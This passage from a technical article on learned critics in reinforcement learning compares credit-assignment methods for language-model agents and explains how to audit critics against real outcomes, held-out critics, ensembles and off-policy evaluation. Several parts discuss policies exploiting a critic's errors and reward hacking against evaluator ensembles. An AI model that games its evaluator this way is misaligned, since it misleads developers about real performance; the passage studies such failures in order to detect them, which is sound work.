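refined value = (estimate + n × average result) / (1 + n)

If the estimate is 0.8 and a single continuation fails, the refined value is 0.4. These values produce the policy's advantages, and the sampled results become training targets for the critic.

The next continuation goes to the state where it should most reduce the expected squared error, which need not be the state with the most uncertain outcome. Their formula gives these scores:

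| Critic's estimate | Results so far | Expected benefit of one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | One failure | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | One success | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | One success | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | Four successes, four failures | 0.002 |

The last row's outcome is the hardest to predict, but eight results have already established its value well enough. The first row gets priority because the evidence contradicts the critic.

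Jiang and colleagues gave each method the same generation budget per training step. These are the results for a 9B model on tasks it had not trained on, in percent:

| Task | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying legal rules | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| Searching a document collection | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| Finding the file to change in a code base (first guess) | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

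VinePPO came last on all three, so spreading continuations evenly did not help within this budget. On the legal tasks, choosing states at random gave 52.7 percent, about the same as GRPO. A rule that favours states with mixed results gave 55.9 percent, so FOCUS's formula adds little to that simpler rule.

FOCUS scored below GRPO on one set of tax calculations and on the hardest legal cases, and the 90 percent interval for its gain on code includes zero. With a 27B model, its lead on the legal tasks shrank to 2 points, and the interval for that lead also includes zero.

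Late in training, agents trained with GRPO made far fewer tool calls and often submitted an answer right after a summary, when they still needed to read more. Agents trained with VinePPO and FOCUS kept using their tools. Jiang and colleagues suspect that giving every part of an attempt the same credit makes it easy to reinforce an early submission that happened to succeed.

### Are critics worth bringing back for long tasks?

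The practical case for critics is stronger on long tasks, because a critic can learn from one attempt at each task. A group method has to start the same task many times, and sampling continuations requires saving and restoring the agent's environment partway through. Restarting or restoring may be impossible after the agent has sent an email or changed a live database.

Generating continuations with the model itself can also take too long. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProAct* that a 4B model needed three to six seconds per move in the number puzzle 2048, where a game lasts hundreds of turns. At that speed, one continuation of 200 moves takes 10 to 20 minutes. They instead used a program that moves at random to finish the games, which produced more than 1,000 continuations in under three seconds. The average result is the value of random play, but mixing it into the training signal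 still improved both PPO and GRPO. This method requires a fast simulator and a task where the results of random moves help to evaluate a position, so it is unlikely to help an agent that does legal research.

However, an ordinary critic is least reliable on long tasks, where it must learn the value of thousands of tokens from one outcome. In Sudoku, which allowed the longest responses in Venkatraman and colleagues' study, the critic performed worse than a simple group average until it received the solution. On the document searches, FOCUS learned more slowly when Jiang and colleagues removed the extra continuations and relied on the critic alone.

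The evidence is therefore strongest for critics that get extra help, such as a reference solution or well-chosen continuations. BPCO and TPPO show that better critic construction also matters, but their evidence comes mainly from mathematics and short programming problems. The models trained in these experiments had at most about 30 billion parameters, and few of the experiments accounted for the critic's computation when assessing its gains. Where restarting a task takes few resources, the simplicity of a group average remains hard to beat.

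## Checking a critic against real outcomes

The critics in the VinePPO experiments had high explained variance, yet for most of training they ranked next steps little better than chance. Most training programs report only explained variance and TD error. Both can look good while the critic is badly wrong, so a proper check has to use real outcomes.

### Why the usual gauges mislead

A low TD error shows that neighbouring estimates are consistent with each other, which they can be without being right. On the combination locks, for example, similar TD errors hid very different value errors. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain this with a formula for the residual, the estimate minus its average one-step target:

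residual = value error now − γ × average value error at the next step

If every value estimate is too high by 1 and γ = 0.99, the errors at the current and next states nearly cancel, leaving a residual of only 0.01. If the errors are the same size but have random signs, the residual's average size is about 1. A critic that is too high by 100 everywhere also has a residual of 1. An average residual of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

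Fujimoto and colleagues compared two ways of training a critic to evaluate a fixed policy. One minimised the TD error directly. The other, *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), repeatedly fitted the critic to targets computed from a frozen copy of itself. On a simulated humanoid, with the noisiest data, direct minimisation reached a mean squared TD error of 0.07, but its estimates were off by 63 percent of the average true value. FQE's TD error was 484, but its estimates were off by 10 percent. Direct minimisation can reduce the TD error by changing the target instead of correcting the estimate.

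TD error is still useful for monitoring. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with value error among critics trained by the same algorithm and tested on the policy's own data.

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the targets the critic reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − Var(target − estimate) / Var(target)

Explained variance is 1 when a critic fits its targets perfectly and 0 when its estimate is constant. When Qi and colleagues trained a critic on bootstrapped targets with λ = 0.99, its explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. Those targets contain the previous critic's estimates. The new critic starts as a copy of the previous one, so it can easily reproduce those estimates, including their errors.

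Suppose every partial response has a true success rate of 0.5, but the critic's estimates vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the bootstrapped targets differ from those estimates by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.02, the critic's explained variance against the targets is 1 − 0.0004/0.0404, or 0.99. Its explained variance against the actual outcomes, which are 0 or 1, is 1 − 0.29/0.25, or −0.16.

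Qi and colleagues therefore switched to observed outcomes both for training the critic and for computing its explained variance. Even then, adding 0.3 to every estimate leaves the explained variance unchanged, because a constant error doesn't affect variance. Randomness in the outcomes also limits the highest possible score. If half the responses have a success rate of 0.3 and half have 0.7, a critic that predicts those rates exactly scores only 0.16.

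Testing a critic on new data does not show how well it predicts real outcomes if the targets are still bootstrapped. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found that a critic for a simulated two-legged walker predicted the kind of target it was trained on well on unseen data, but was off by about 50 percent from the true values. It was still useful as a baseline, since agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

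### Running the policy to the end

A direct audit compares the critic's predictions with what happens:

1. Freeze the policy and the critic, run the policy, and pick states at random from its new episodes. States from old data may be ones the policy no longer visits.
2. Return to each state and let the policy finish many times. To check a Q value, take the action in question first.
3. Compute the return of each run with the critic's own reward and discount factor, and compare the average with the estimate.
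4. Make the comparison separately for states near the end and far from it, and for actions that are common and rare in the training data.

Suppose the critic gives a half-hung shirt a 0.70 chance of success, and the policy succeeds in 232 of 400 runs from there. The measured value is 232/400 = 0.58, with a standard error of

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 400) ≈ 0.025

The gap of 0.12 is almost five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.53 to 0.63, so the critic overestimates this state by about 0.07 to 0.17. With only 20 runs, the standard error would be 0.11, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

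Outside a simulator, a robot can rarely return to exactly the same state. Its engineers can instead use one run from each of 400 states, which measures the average error about as precisely. But errors in opposite directions cancel in that average. If the critic gives every state 0.7, and half of the states are really worth 0.9 and half 0.5, the average error is zero.

Splitting a critic's errors by distance from the end of the episode and by how rare the action is helps to find their cause. Errors that grow with distance from the end suggest that bootstrapping errors are accumulating, while errors confined to rare actions suggest that the critic is extrapolating. In the TPPO study, Wang and colleagues found that their critic's error grew toward the end of a response. That critic had learned from final outcomes, so accumulated bootstrapping errors cannot be the reason.

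Checking a critic against real outcomes takes a lot of sampling. In the main audit, two models each wrote eight responses to each of the same 64 prompts at five checkpoints in training. The researchers stopped every response at nine points, from 10 to 90 percent of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from each point, for a total of 5.9 million. Even so, at the last checkpoint only a third of the measured changes in value under the PPO model exceeded one standard error. The audit could also miss a mistake that the model corrected before the next stopping point.

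Early states take the most computing time to check. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) reports that, for a language model agent that repairs computer networks, one GPU hour was enough for 618 continuations from late turns but only 17.8 from the first three. At those rates, 400 runs would take about 39 minutes from a late state and 22 hours from an early one. Evaluating every action in 30 repair attempts would take an estimated 6,000 hours.

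### Testing whether the critic ranks actions correctly

A critic's estimates can be inaccurate and still rank actions correctly. Suppose pushing is worth 0.7 and regripping 0.4. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.6 are both too high by 0.2, but they rank the actions correctly. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 have the right average but rank regripping above pushing.

To test whether a critic ranks actions correctly, an auditor has to try several actions from the same state, run each to the end many times, and compare the order of the results with the order of the estimates. Actions with similar success rates need many runs. If two actions succeed 60 and 55 percent of the time, each needs about 780 runs before the expected difference equals two standard errors.

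Comparisons across different states cannot replace this test. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a critic to choose among up to 32 movements proposed by a robot's imitation policy. Before trying new critics on the robot, they had each one score stored sets of proposals and checked whether higher scores went with successful attempts. But the robot had never carried out the alternative proposals, so their outcomes were unknown. A critic could do well on this check by distinguishing easy states from hard ones, which would not help it choose an action in a given state.

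### Why the training critic cannot confirm an improvement

Training a policy to raise a critic's estimates will usually raise them, even if the policy doesn't get better. This happened when the robot learned to slide the hanger into the sleeve too fast.

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDPG*, measured such a rise on real robots. One two-armed robot put AirPods earphones into their case, and another cooked scrambled eggs. At 80 states from human demonstrations of each task, the researchers sampled 50 movements from the policy before and after reinforcement learning. They scored all of them with the same final critic:

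| Average predicted value | AirPods | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 53.8 |
| Movements in the demonstrations | 33.6 | 54.2 |
| Policy after reinforcement learning | 37.7 | 59.7 |

By the critic's estimates, both policies went from slightly worse than the human operators to clearly better. The same critic scored them throughout, so the rise comes from the policies and not from a change in the scoring. But Shi and colleagues point out that these scores cannot distinguish real gains from exploitation of the critic's errors. The policies' movements were only 1 to 2 percent further from nearby demonstrations than before, but a change that small does not rule out exploitation.

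The researchers also tested the critic on movements it had not helped to choose. In 50 attempts by the imitation policy on each task, movements in the direction the critic favoured tended to be followed by more progress. The rank correlation was 0.36 for AirPods and 0.28 for eggs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is some evidence that the critic was informative near the imitation policy's behaviour, but the same learned model supplied both the critic's rewards and the measure of progress, so the critic and the measure could share errors.

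Task results are better evidence. The success rate on 25 AirPods cases rose from 64 percent with imitation to 92 percent, and the egg-cooking score rose from 64 to 86 percent of the available points. These results show that the policies improved, but not whether the critic correctly predicted how much they would improve.

### Held-out critics, ensembles and off-policy evaluation

When running the policy is expensive, engineers often turn to checks that use only existing data.

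| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out critic | Errors specific to the training critic | Errors both critics share |
| Ensemble disagreement | Errors that differ between critics | Errors all the critics share |
| Off-policy evaluation | Wrong predictions about a policy whose actions the data cover | Effects of actions missing from the data |

A *held-out critic* is trained on separate episodes and is not used to train the policy. If the policy has exploited a chance pattern in the training critic's data, the held-out critic will often give it a lower score than the training critic does. But if both critics fit a straight line to pulls between −1 and 1, both will predict certain success for a pull of 3. The held-out critic also stops being independent if engineers keep choosing the policy it rates highest, because they are then selecting policies that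 benefit from its errors.

Held-out episodes can show when a critic has started to memorise. Ankile and colleagues measured how often one of their critics gave a successful attempt a higher value than a failed one, where chance is 50 percent. With further training, this figure rose to 100 percent on the training episodes but fell from 94 to 90 percent on one held-out set and from 91 to 86 percent on another. They kept the earlier version, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

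Ensemble disagreement treats the spread of several critics' estimates as a sign of uncertainty. For any group of critics estimating one value,

average squared error = squared error of their mean + variance between them

Disagreement between critics measures only the last term. If five critics all estimate 0.70 for the state worth 0.58, they agree but are all 0.12 too high. Two critics that estimate 0.48 and 0.68 disagree widely, but their mean is correct. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a related result for models that judge responses. Without outside evidence or further assumptions, the models' scores cannot reveal an error all the models share.

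Disagreement may also be least informative about error when actions differ from those of a trained policy, which is when it matters most. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five models that predict the outcomes of actions. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. These models predict future observations, not returns, so the result could differ for critics.

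*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from data that other policies collected. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new critic for the finished policy, and its accuracy depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that policy would produce. On five simulated robots, Fujimoto and colleagues found average errors of at most 11 percent of the true value with the policy's own data, and between 10 and 30 percent with the noisiest data. Methods that reweight recorded returns avoid bootstrapping, but on long tasks a few recordings can receive nearly all the weight.

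Ankile and colleagues compared FQE's estimates with measured success for 16 earlier policies on a task where the robot inserts a marker into a holder. The rank correlation was 0.54 across all 16 policies but −0.37 among the six trained by one of the methods. FQE's estimates were also higher when the critic chose the movements in several cases where the robot did about equally well without it. On another task, threading a nut, three new critics had different results in the offline tests, but the robot succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts with each. Ankile and colleagues ended up using offline checks to spot deterioration and robot trials to measure performance.

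None of the three checks detects a wrong reward if it uses the same reward as the critic.

### When outcomes are too late or too costly

Even when outcomes take years to arrive or do damage when they occur, partial checks can prove a critic wrong. With no intermediate rewards and no discounting, a correct critic's average estimate over a set of attempts should stay level as they unfold, with finished attempts counted at their actual outcomes. If the average is 0.70 at the start and 0.63 a minute later, at least one of those figures is wrong. An average that stays at 0.70 doesn't prove the critic right, because both figures could be wrong by the same amount.

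A finer version groups states or actions by their estimated value and compares each group's average estimate with its average one-step target. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this on held-out recordings. The comparison can show that estimates near 0.9 are too high relative to their one-step targets. But with γ = 0.99, if every estimate is 0.12 too high, the gap is only 0.0012, which noise can easily hide.

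A company can also measure how well last year's critic predicted the results of last year's policy, much as researchers validate a surrogate index on completed experiments. Accurate predictions support the method, but they apply to the new critic only if the new policy reaches similar states and the same causes still produce the same effects.

A few complete runs can put an upper bound on how common a failure is. If a robot hangs 100 shirts without tearing one, its true tearing rate is probably below 3 percent. That bound may still be too high to be useful. If the reward is 1 for a hung shirt and -50 for a torn one, a tearing rate of 3 percent would subtract an average of 1.5 per attempt, which is more than the robot can gain by hanging shirts.

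A consequence that lies beyond every recording, like the repair of the machine that is run hard, can escape all of these checks.
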